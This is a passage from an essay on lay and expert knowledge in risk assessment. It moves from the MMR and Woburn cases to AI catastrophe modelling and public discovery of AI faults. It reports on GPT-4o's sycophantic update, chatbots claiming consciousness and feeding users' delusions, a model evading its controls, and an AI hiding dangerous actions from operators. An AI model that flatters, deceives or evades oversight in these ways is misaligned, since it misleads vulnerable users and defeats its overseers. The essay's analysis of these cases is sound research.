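They also considered how two groups of specialists could combine their knowledge. Only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field, so the ministry's scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to use the farmers' advice. Failing that, a go-between such as a Greenpeace scientist could have put the farmers' case in terms the ministry recognised. But a go-between may pass on only the part of a case that fits his own specialism. Shobita Parthasarathy raises this objection about the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, where Marc Edwards, a specialist in lead, took up the residents' complaints. His findings led the city to change its water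 supply, but Parthasarathy argues that focusing on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, including Legionnaires' disease. In *Virtual diversity revisited*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) reply that a better go-between would have dealt with all the complaints, and that solving one problem was still a success.

Collins and Evans wanted a theory that could sometimes recommend less participation. In July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a speeding train into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman invited the public to conclude that it was safe. But other experts noticed that the board had removed the wheels from the wagon carrying the flask. The wheels might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. There were also no rails beyond the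 point of impact to pierce the flask. That December, US agencies crashed a Boeing 720 carrying 75 dummies to test a fuel designed to prevent fires. Viewers saw the aircraft burn, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Experts thought the fire was much less severe than it looked and that some passengers could have escaped.

These tests show that people can watch an experiment without being able to interpret it. They are weaker evidence against public participation, because the spectators had no say in how the tests were designed. Collins and Evans themselves note that viewers seem to have found the chairman's conclusion unconvincing.

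Their account of the sheep farmers also has a weakness. They credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, since Sellafield had been nearby for decades. But people cannot see or smell caesium, and nobody had measured it on the fell tops before 1986, so living with it could not have taught the farmers how it moved through soil and grass. The farmers were specialists in hill sheep, which is also what their successful predictions were about.

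### Who decides what the question is?

Wynne, whose research Collins and Evans had reinterpreted, did not accept their favourable account of the farmers. In *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003), he objected to "propositionalism", the habit of treating public disputes as if they were only about whether a factual statement is true. *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008) restates the argument. In his view, people who oppose a technology object mainly because officials and experts have already decided that risk is the only issue, rather than because experts have excluded them from calculating its risks. For instance, regulators treated genetically modified crops as a question of scientific risk, while members of the public might also want to know who would own and control the technology and what it was for.

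Critics accused Wynne of romanticising the public, which he denies. He grants that scientists know more than other people about technical questions within their training. But he argues that every citizen has a right to help decide what the issue is, and therefore which kinds of knowledge are relevant to it. A finding can be true but irrelevant to the issue, and he does not think specialists have special authority to define the issue. He also does not think the public's concerns can simply be passed to politicians, because many of them are about science, such as whether scientists exaggerate how much they can predict and control.

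The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff made a related objection in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that the public not only supplies missing expertise but also challenges the questions that experts have agreed to answer. Without that challenge, experts may give good answers to the wrong questions. In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), she added that governments now rarely ask scientists for facts from within their disciplines. Instead, they ask for judgments, based on incomplete evidence, on matters that no discipline covers. Such judgments are partly about values, so citizens have reason to examine how an advisory body works, as well as whether its members are unbiased and their science is sound.

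Collins and Evans answered their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003). They had never denied citizens a say, since their 2002 paper divided each decision into a political part, in which everyone with a stake has rights, and a technical part, in which only expertise counts. In *Politics of the Third Wave and Elective Modernism*, written with Martin Weinel, they attribute some of the hostility to confusing terminology and to their own failure to discuss institutions. They want specialists to answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, in public, before anyone makes the decision, which they agree is always political. *Expertise revisited II*, by the same three, also distinguishes the political framing of a problem from its technical formulation. Collins and colleagues still maintain that science and politics remain distinct even when thoroughly mixed, like the oil and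 water in an emulsion.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are answering different questions. Wynne asks who may decide what an assessment is about, while Collins and Evans ask whose answer to trust once that is decided, so one can agree with both. But Wynne's case for public framing rests mainly on people's rights as citizens. It therefore supports the normative reason for participation that Fiorino described, but doesn't show that the public is better at estimating risks. Wynne is right, though, that choosing the question and answering it overlap. The farmworkers could change the question about 2,4,5-T because they knew how people actually sprayed it.

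### The MMR vaccine

This disagreement mattered a great deal when the question was whether a vaccine had harmed children. Britain introduced a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) in 1988. In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children with bowel and developmental disorders. In eight of them, the parents or a doctor had linked the start of the behavioural symptoms to the vaccine. Networks of parents had been raising similar concerns since the early 1990s, according to the anthropologist Melissa Leach's *MMR Mobilisation* (2005), which treats their activity as a form of citizen science. Some scientists supported the parents, who at that stage looked much like the families in Woburn.

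Many of these parents had seen a child who was starting to talk fall silent and withdraw some time after the injection. But British children had the vaccine at around 13 months, and parents often first notice signs of autism in the second year of life, whether or not the child has been vaccinated. Suppose, for illustration, that 540,000 children receive the vaccine each year, that one in 200 of them is autistic, and that their parents notice the first signs at times spread evenly over the second year. Then 2,700 families a year will notice signs, about 225 of them in the month after the injection, even if the vaccine has no effect on autism.

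Each of those families knows about one child who had the vaccine and developed autism, an experience Collins and colleagues call "emotionally overwhelming but statistically meaningless". To find out whether the vaccine was responsible, someone must also count the vaccinated children who did not develop autism and the unvaccinated children who did. Parents cannot get these counts by watching their own child more carefully.

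Publicity about the MMR vaccine also affected what parents remembered. *Recall bias, MMR, and autism* (Andrews et al., 2002) compared parents whose children were diagnosed before the publicity with parents whose children were diagnosed afterwards. All the children had lost skills they once had. Parents in the later group were more likely to remember the loss as coming shortly after the vaccine. Even a complete collection of their accounts would therefore have partly reflected what they had heard in the news.

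Epidemiologists made the missing comparisons. In Denmark, Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed about 537,000 children and found that autism was 8% less common among those who had received the MMR vaccine, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% less common to 24% more common. Hideo Honda and colleagues (2005) studied part of the Japanese city of Yokohama, where doctors had stopped giving MMR in 1993. Autism diagnoses kept rising among children born after that, none of whom had received the vaccine.

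Parents could reply that vaccination might harm a few susceptible children without noticeably changing the average. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) tested this in a second Danish study, of about 657,000 children. They found no increased risk of autism among children with an autistic brother or sister, or in the period after vaccination. For the whole group, the upper end of the confidence interval was a 2% increase. No study can rule out an extremely rare effect, but such an effect could explain only a few of the cases that parents reported.

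The mistake had serious consequences. In England, the share of children who had received MMR by age two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008. Wakefield had not disclosed that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers were paying him. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the paper and the General Medical Council struck him off the medical register.

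Collins thought his own field had done badly. In Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*, he said social scientists had represented the parents' views well but had not considered MMR as a piece of science, and that there had never been a real scientific controversy. Collins and colleagues later wrote that Wynne and Jasanoff had led others in STS in supporting the parents, but this is one side's recollection, based largely on academic meetings. Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop record Wynne as saying that the parents were asking "relevant questions" and that others were unreasonably dismissing them, which is a weaker claim than that the parents were right about autism.

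Some of the parents' questions were relevant. Poltorak, Leach and colleagues (2005) studied how parents in Brighton thought about MMR for their own children, and found that they considered much more than the scientific information they had received. Whether the health service should have offered worried parents three separate vaccines was partly a question of values, but whether MMR causes autism was an empirical question, and framing it differently would not have changed the answer.

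### How often are lay warnings right?

In 1998 an official could not have told from the parents' sincerity, or from the detail of what they had seen, that the MMR parents would prove wrong and the Woburn families had probably been right. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only after they collected data on other people's children. Woburn then became a standard case in books on lay knowledge. If a hundred towns suspect their water and three are right, a book about those three will leave out the ninety-seven that were wrong. Sceptics who cite only MMR make the same mistake by leaving out the cases where lay people were right.

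The best evidence would be a count of all the warnings of a certain kind. Michael Goodman and colleagues (2012) came close to this in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, which collected 428 state and federal investigations of suspected clusters since 1990. The investigations covered 567 possible excesses of particular cancers. Investigators confirmed 72 of these (13%), linked three to a suspected exposure, with varying confidence, and found a clear cause for only one.

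Investigations of suspected cancer clusters rarely find a cause. Some of the unexplained clusters may still have had one, since two or three extra cases in a town give statisticians very little data. A low success rate is not always a reason to stop looking. A health department might think it worth investigating 200 clusters to find one poisoned water supply, especially if the early checks are cheap.

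A National Research Council panel reached a more favourable conclusion about participation in general. It reported in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) that participation improves both the quality and the legitimacy of agencies' decisions when they do it well, though badly run participation can make things worse. The panel advised agencies to be open about their assumptions and uncertainties, address both facts and values explicitly, have official analyses independently reviewed or investigate jointly with the people affected, and reconsider conclusions when new information arrives.

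Some of the panel's evidence came from Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, who had scored 239 published case studies of participation in US environmental decisions. Beierle reported in 2002 that most contained evidence that participants had improved on the existing plan or contributed information, ideas or analysis. The case studies include failures, so they are better evidence than a handful of famous cases. But researchers may be less inclined to write up a process that achieved nothing. Many participants represented companies, government bodies or environmental groups, some of which had their own scientists. Beierle was also judging the quality of decisions, which can improve even if the residents are mistaken about the hazard.

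None of these studies gives a success rate for lay knowledge as a whole, and such a figure would not be much use because reliability depends on the claim. The same person may say that the instructions on a drum are illegible and that a factory is causing leukaemia, but the first claim is far more likely to be correct.

### When experience is a good guide

Psychologists have compared good and bad judgment among professionals, so their conclusions are not drawn only from successes. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only if their surroundings contain regular patterns and they have enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses caring for premature babies could sometimes detect an infection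 before a blood test did. Stock pickers do not become reliable simply through long experience. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is right.

These conditions fit the lay cases well, most obviously the condition of repeated contact. A hill farmer has watched thousands of sheep over many seasons, and will have seen how some of them fare when fenced in. Most parents see only one or two children go through their second year. The MMR networks brought many families together, but these families already suspected the vaccine, so adding more of them did not supply the missing comparison.

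People also have to be able to observe the outcome. Farmers can see that a sheep is thin, and AIDS patients knew when their friends were sharing pills. Newfoundland's fishers knew what was in their own nets, but their catches were an unreliable guide to the number of cod in the sea.

Quick feedback lets people connect an action with its result and correct their mistakes. A farmer who puts too many lambs on a valley pasture will soon run out of grass. The connection is harder to see when a child develops leukaemia, which may appear years after an exposure, when many other things have happened to the child.

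Even when all this holds, lay knowledge will improve an assessment only if it covers something the experts left out or got wrong. This is most likely with local conditions, because experts usually work with general models and may never have visited the place. Local people can be one-sided too. Collins and Evans point out that residents near a proposed quarry will know exactly what damage it could do but may know little about its benefits to the wider region.

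These tests apply to each claim separately, not to a person's knowledge as a whole. Frances Glascoe's research on developmental screening in the 1990s found that asking parents about their concerns identified roughly three-quarters of children with developmental problems. Parents can compare what their child does from one month to the next, so they are well placed to notice changes, but that does not put them in a position to know the cause.

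## Can anyone's experience inform the assessment of a catastrophe that has never happened?

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so nobody has had the repeated contact and quick feedback that made Cumbrian farmers' judgements about sheep reliable. A sceptic can accept everything the farmers got right and still deny that lay people know anything useful about this hazard. The best reply is that a catastrophe would consist of smaller events, many of them familiar to people outside AI research.

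### The argument from lack of precedent

Everyday experience of AI is a poor guide to rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, someone who used chatbots for three years would still have a 97% chance of seeing none. Three years without a catastrophe therefore barely help to distinguish a 1% annual risk from no risk, though they may make the user feel safe.

Users also see little of how the systems work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make decisions in opaque ways and can fail in ways that hide the error. An office worker may therefore miss a mistake in a fluent report written by an AI tool.

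Hill farmers' knowledge can stay reliable for decades, whereas knowledge of an AI model may be out of date within months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten of its attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the attack in six out of ten. Anyone who had judged the later model's danger from experience with the earlier one would have been wrong.

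Secrecy also makes assessment harder. To judge how likely a biological attack is, people may need to know which steps are hard and how an attacker might get round them, but publishing that information would help attackers. A panel of citizens would have to rely on a summary it could not check.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible", because AI was too new and too hard. He was explaining who should set the rules. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted the leading companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom, and according to Futurism he added that nobody in government could get it right.

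Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, replied in *Science* with *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (2024). He argued that if AI will be the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies. This is a good normative reason for involving the public, but Schmidt could agree that AI matters to everyone and still maintain that outsiders do not understand it. Stilgoe also wrote that understanding AI's risks will require a large dose of public participation. That does contradict Schmidt, but defending it requires evidence of what the public would add, and the technology's importance doesn't provide that.

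Developers' staff see new models before almost anyone else, so Schmidt's remark is much more plausible as a claim about capabilities than as one about consequences, such as how a hospital would cope if its records system failed.

### Specialists lack feedback too

The argument from lack of precedent also applies to the people who now make the assessments. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge that there is very little data on harm caused by AI, which makes it hard to check risk models against events. They fill the gap with expert elicitation. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but nobody can do this for general-purpose AI used in open-ended settings.

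The numbers in current risk models reflect these limits. Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the expected harm from AI-assisted attacks so that regulators could hold every developer to the same minimum standard. They concluded that the evidence on biological attacks was too thin to support a figure. They did produce figures for cyberattacks, but they described the inputs as their own illustrative estimates, which a mature version of the model would replace.

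AI researchers get fast feedback on some questions. They find out within hours whether a model can solve a task, and incidents such as the one at Hugging Face show them how a model can get past the controls around it. But they get no such feedback on whether a society would withstand a much worse event. By the standard Kahneman and Klein proposed for professional judgment, we should trust researchers' intuitions about models more than their intuitions about catastrophes.

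The lack of precedent for an AI catastrophe is a reason to distrust anyone's overall impression of the risk, and to look for smaller questions that somebody does have evidence about. It doesn't make everyone's opinion equally good. If neither AI researchers nor nurses have evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, asking both groups won't produce any.

### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

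Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate the risk of reactor accidents that had not yet happened. Jackson and colleagues trace the modern method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study made the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator might succeed or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Analysts could then estimate the probability of each smaller event and combine those probabilities, without a record of past meltdowns.

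Murray and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, multiplying how often something starts a chain of events by the probability that the chain runs to the end and by the harm if it does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists human mistakes and the success or failure of protective barriers among the things such a chain should include. Many of these steps would take place in hospitals, control rooms, offices and homes. An AI researcher may be able to say whether a model could send a false instruction to an electricity substation, but the people on shift know whether anyone would question it.

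Risk modellers already consult people outside AI research. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), four cybersecurity experts helped develop nine attack scenarios, and nine experts took part in a Delphi study of how much AI would help the attackers. The same reasoning would justify inviting people who run the organisations under attack.

Anterola and colleagues describe several gaps in their information. They wanted to know how often identity checks let the wrong customer through and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, because both affect whether a developer can keep a dangerous model away from attackers. They also wanted insurance claims and records of how organisations had responded to attacks. Fraud investigators and claims handlers might fill these gaps because they deal with these matters every day.

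Members of the public have already supplied one of the model's inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws partly on surveys that asked British businesses and American individuals whether they had been victims. Respondents didn't need to know anything about AI to report what had happened to them, and analysts scaled up their answers. The crimes they reported were ordinary rather than catastrophic, but a model of the extra harm from AI needs a baseline.

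In the earlier blackout example, an engineer corrected the analysts about equipment. Practitioners can also correct them about how people behave. The table uses invented numbers for an AI system that helps to run a chemical plant. Each probability after the first is conditional on the previous step.

| Step | Analysts' first estimate | After hearing from operators |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system takes a dangerous action during the year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
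| The operators do not notice | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Nobody contains the damage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All three happen | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The analysts assume that an alarm will alert the operators four times out of five. The operators then explain that this alarm goes off several times a shift, nearly always for no reason, and that everyone has learned to ignore it. If the analysts raise the probability that the alarm fails to alert the operators from 0.2 to 0.8, the estimated risk quadruples, from one in 500 to one in 125.

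Operators do have this kind of problem with alarms. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. But the operators' report would not by itself justify a figure of 0.8, because people who ignore a familiar false alarm may still react to an unusual one. The plant could check by examining its records or staging a dangerous event without warning the shift.

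### What the example leaves out

Multiplying the three figures is valid only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. An analyst who estimates them separately may miss a common cause. If the operators ignore alarms because the plant is short of staff, the same shortage may make it harder to contain the damage. Raising the last figure from 0.1 to 0.5 would bring the product to 0.04, or one in 25. The operators' report would then affect two steps, and an analyst who changed only one would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

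AI could be the common cause. A system capable enough to do something dangerous may also be capable of hiding it, in which case no alarm goes off and the operators' response to alarms makes no difference. Anterola and colleagues face a related difficulty with human attackers, since a team skilled enough to complete one stage of a biological attack is more likely to complete the next. They therefore estimate the stages separately for each type of attacker. Their cyber model does not make this adjustment, and they say it neglects correlations between stages.

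There may also be more than one route to a catastrophe. Suppose the AI system in the example has a separate 1% chance each year of causing the same disaster in a way that bypasses the operators. The operators' correction would then raise the total risk from about 1.2% to about 1.8%, so the risk would grow by half instead of quadrupling. Practitioners' knowledge matters most when it concerns a step on the most likely route, and analysts may need AI specialists to tell them which route that is.

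The operators can contribute least to assessing scenarios in which people cannot respond effectively to the AI. If a system can act before anyone has time to react, and can defeat any attempt to contain it, the second and third figures are both close to 1. The total is then close to 0.1 whatever the operators do, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the AI system. Some of the people most worried about losing control of AI have such scenarios in mind. Practitioners could still question whether one is physically possible, for instance by pointing out which equipment can only be operated by hand, but they could not settle how capable a future system will be.

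Some risks do not fit into a chain. Murray and colleagues do not claim their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Even for sudden disasters, analysts can only multiply the probabilities of the steps in chains they have thought of. Asking practitioners what else could go wrong may add some chains to the list, but no one can know that the list is complete.

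Secrecy hinders this kind of contribution less than it hinders a public debate about the whole risk. An assessor can ask an operator what happens when an alarm goes off without describing the attack that might set it off. The answer may also be sensitive, because an attacker would want to know which alarms people ignore. The assessor might therefore have to collect it in confidence and publish only the revised estimate.

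### Know-how in weapons programmes

The closest precedent in STS for practitioners' accounts changing how a catastrophic hazard is assessed is research on weapons programmes. Officials assessing whether a new state or a terrorist group could build a nuclear or biological weapon have few past cases to go on, and they have often concentrated on whether it could obtain the materials, equipment and published science. Sociologists studied past programmes and asked people who had done the work to find out whether having these would be enough.

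MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Most of us can ride a bicycle, for example, but could not write instructions that would teach someone else to do it. If weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

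The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). They sought no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, but could still ask in reasonable detail how designers went about their work. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a summary for newspaper readers, they report that the designers insisted that computer simulations had not removed the need for human judgment. Designers have an interest in thinking themselves hard to replace, so their testimony needs support from elsewhere.

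The history of the atomic bomb provides some evidence that building a weapon takes know-how that written documents don't convey. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American design. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Missing know-how may not explain the whole delay, because much of that time went on producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. Dennis gives an American example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. A second weapons laboratory, set up in 1952, had access to all the written knowledge of the first, yet its first two tests failed. The new laboratory was also trying unfamiliar designs, which may have contributed to the failures.

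MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their argument by acknowledging that later builders of nuclear weapons know the task is possible, may be able to borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler route to a crude weapon. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge is more likely to slow a programme and make it more expensive than to stop it.

Kathleen Vogel, an STS researcher, applied the argument to biological weapons in a 2013 intelligence journal article, *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*. In 2002, American virologists had made a virus from commercially available materials, and their published account caused alarm about how easily terrorists might do the same. Vogel found that the experiment had depended on a skill the team could learn only through practice, and that people without it had failed to repeat the work even with the materials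 and written instructions. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by the biological weapons specialist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a similar problem in the Soviet programme. One factory there took five years to produce a weapon designed elsewhere, although it had received extensive instructions and samples, and scientists from the original institute had to come and work alongside the staff.

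Skilled people often stop noticing what they know, and Vogel argued that an outsider's questions may be needed to bring it out. She observed that US intelligence agencies had recruited many more biologists as advisers but apparently no social scientists. She proposed mixed teams, with some outsiders assigned to challenge the prevailing view. In Collins and Evans's terms, the outsider would need interactional expertise in virology.

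This research supports consulting practitioners, not the public at large. Practitioners' knowledge can raise or lower an assessment of the threat. The weapons designers and virologists made it look smaller, while the operators in the invented example made it look larger. The threat estimates are also hard to test, because the rarity of biological attacks could mean that the know-how is hard to acquire or that very few people have seriously tried.

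First-hand accounts can also be false. Vogel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, discusses the mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States believed Iraq had before the 2003 invasion. The main source, an Iraqi engineer, was persuasive because he said he had worked on them. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion, and the engineer later admitted that he had made the story up.

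### Has recent AI weakened the argument?

Technology was already replacing some tacit knowledge before the current generation of AI. Dennis gives the example of a standard technique for copying DNA. Each laboratory once relied on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now buys a machine and trains people to use it. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but they also warned that ignoring such knowledge distorts perceptions of the threat.

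An AI model might go further by answering a beginner's questions at each step. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that this removes the barrier. The model's answers are still explicit instructions, which a beginner may be unable to check or adapt to local conditions. Teams and organisations also develop know-how that no single member has. She thinks most assessments concentrate on the early stages of a weapons programme and neglect the difficulty of making all the stages work together.

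Written tests make AI look more capable of supplying know-how than she suggests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports how the company's models did on multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. Every model scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. A model trained on text can evidently learn some of what specialists regard as unwritten knowledge. But choosing the right answer from a list is easier than recognising and fixing a problem at a laboratory bench.

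Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested how well novices perform in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that represented the skills of concern. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

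So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, and participants with AI tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and more than a doubling of the chance of success.

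These models are now well over a year old, so the result doesn't show how much help their successors would give. Anterola and colleagues report that by April 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were, as a precaution, treating their newest models as able to give people with basic training significant help with biological weapons. They also note that most tests cover the stages where information is the main barrier. The later stages, where physical work and tacit knowledge matter more, have no agreed tests.

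The argument from tacit knowledge is already much weaker for attacks that take place entirely in software. Hackers have know-how too, but a beginner does not need to learn it when an AI model completes a 32-step attack by itself. Most of the remaining barriers are on the defenders' side, where the relevant practitioners are the people who run the networks and would have to restore them.

AI has therefore weakened the claim that the need for know-how will permanently keep dangerous weapons out of most people's reach. It is still worth asking practitioners which steps are difficult, but their answers now go out of date sooner. A virologist with twenty years of experience may be right that beginners have always failed at a certain point and still be wrong about beginners who use next year's model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends observing scientists who use AI in their experiments to see what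 they can do with it, where they get stuck and how they solve the problem. Assessors would have to repeat those observations as the models improve.

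## What have people outside the laboratories found out about AI that developers had missed?

Since chatbots reached a mass audience in late 2022, users, patients' families, amateur hackers and organisations attacked by AI agents have exposed faults in AI systems. In most cases the developers already knew that such a fault was possible, but had underestimated how bad it was in ordinary use or had not realised that it was happening.

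### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and four days later began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem before release.

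OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them on measures such as correctness and safety, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

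Users also influenced the decision to launch. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and no pre-launch test measured it. The company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

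Public, specific complaints from users then helped to expose the fault, though OpenAI lists user feedback as only one of several signals it watched over the first weekend. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, repeats a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, which it supplied. OpenAI's launch checks had not included such a test.

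Users showed how severe sycophancy had become in GPT-4o, although developers already knew of the hazard. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in that model for some time, and Anthropic researchers had published evidence in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one (Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*).

The public had supplied both the misleading ratings and the useful complaints. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer, and most of us like being told we are right. To complain about flattery, a user has to ask whether the answer was any good. A developer that collects only ratings will learn what people enjoy and may train the model to do more of it.

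OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process, said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, and planned an early trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It also said it had learned how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Members of the public had already warned about overreliance in 2023.

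### Delusions and crises

In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no confirmed cases. Most of the early cases became known in 2025, when users and their relatives described people who had talked to a chatbot for hours and come to believe, for example, that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious.

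Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old Canadian, started the Human Line Project that year to bring such people together. The Pulitzer Center describes one man, Jim, who became seriously unwell while talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot, although he had never had psychosis or mania before. After he recovered, he found the group through a news article. The project's support group had around 200 members by January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), and some of the moderators had been through a delusional episode themselves. Brisson later told Futurism that people had submitted 350 cases.

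Members also had the full text of their conversations, which is better evidence than anyone's memory. Researchers at Stanford University analysed logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and the Human Line Project supplied many of these logs. They contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. The researchers listed 28 things a user or chatbot might do, such as express a delusion or claim to be conscious, and searched the messages for each.

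In about a fifth of their messages, chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in long conversations. In a few cases a chatbot failed to intervene when a user talked about hurting themselves or someone else. Jared Moore, one of the researchers, told Futurism that these were "edge cases" in the group but obviously concerning.

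The length of the conversations matters because a test made up of short exchanges could miss the problem. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI after finding his conversations with ChatGPT. The company denies responsibility for his death. On the day of the lawsuit, it publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. It said it had learned this over time, so the families may have forced it to discuss in public a weakness it already knew about.

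Like the Woburn parents with their map, the Human Line Project gathered cases that no authority was counting but could not show from those cases alone what had caused the illness. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, and that 800 million people use a chatbot. About 200,000 users would then develop psychosis each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would discuss their delusions with a chatbot. So 350 reports cannot show whether chatbots have raised the rate.

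Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that there is not yet enough research to tell whether AI-driven delusions are a new phenomenon or a new outlet for existing psychotic tendencies. One researcher it interviewed thinks both can be true. The Stanford study cannot settle this either, because everyone in it had reported harm. To find out whether a chatbot's claims of consciousness make people ill, researchers would also need logs from people who had equally long conversations and stayed well.

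The logs are much stronger evidence of what the chatbots said than of whether they made anyone ill. If a chatbot tells a frightened man that his theory will change the world, the developer has a problem to fix, whether or not the man would have become ill anyway. The farmworkers' account of how they sprayed 2,4,5-T was useful in the same way.

Residents of Woburn could telephone their neighbours to find out how many children were healthy, but chatbot users can't make a similar count because only the company can search everyone's conversations. OpenAI did this search and estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The figure includes people who were already ill, so it is not an estimate of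 harm. But it gives an idea of how many people might be at risk, which volunteers could not have worked out from the cases sent to them. OpenAI also consulted more than 170 clinicians and reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations.

Rates are just as hard to calculate from public collections of other AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have run since 2020, relies largely on news coverage, so it misses failures that journalists don't report. It is useful for showing that a kind of failure has happened at least once.

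### Inviting the public to break the models

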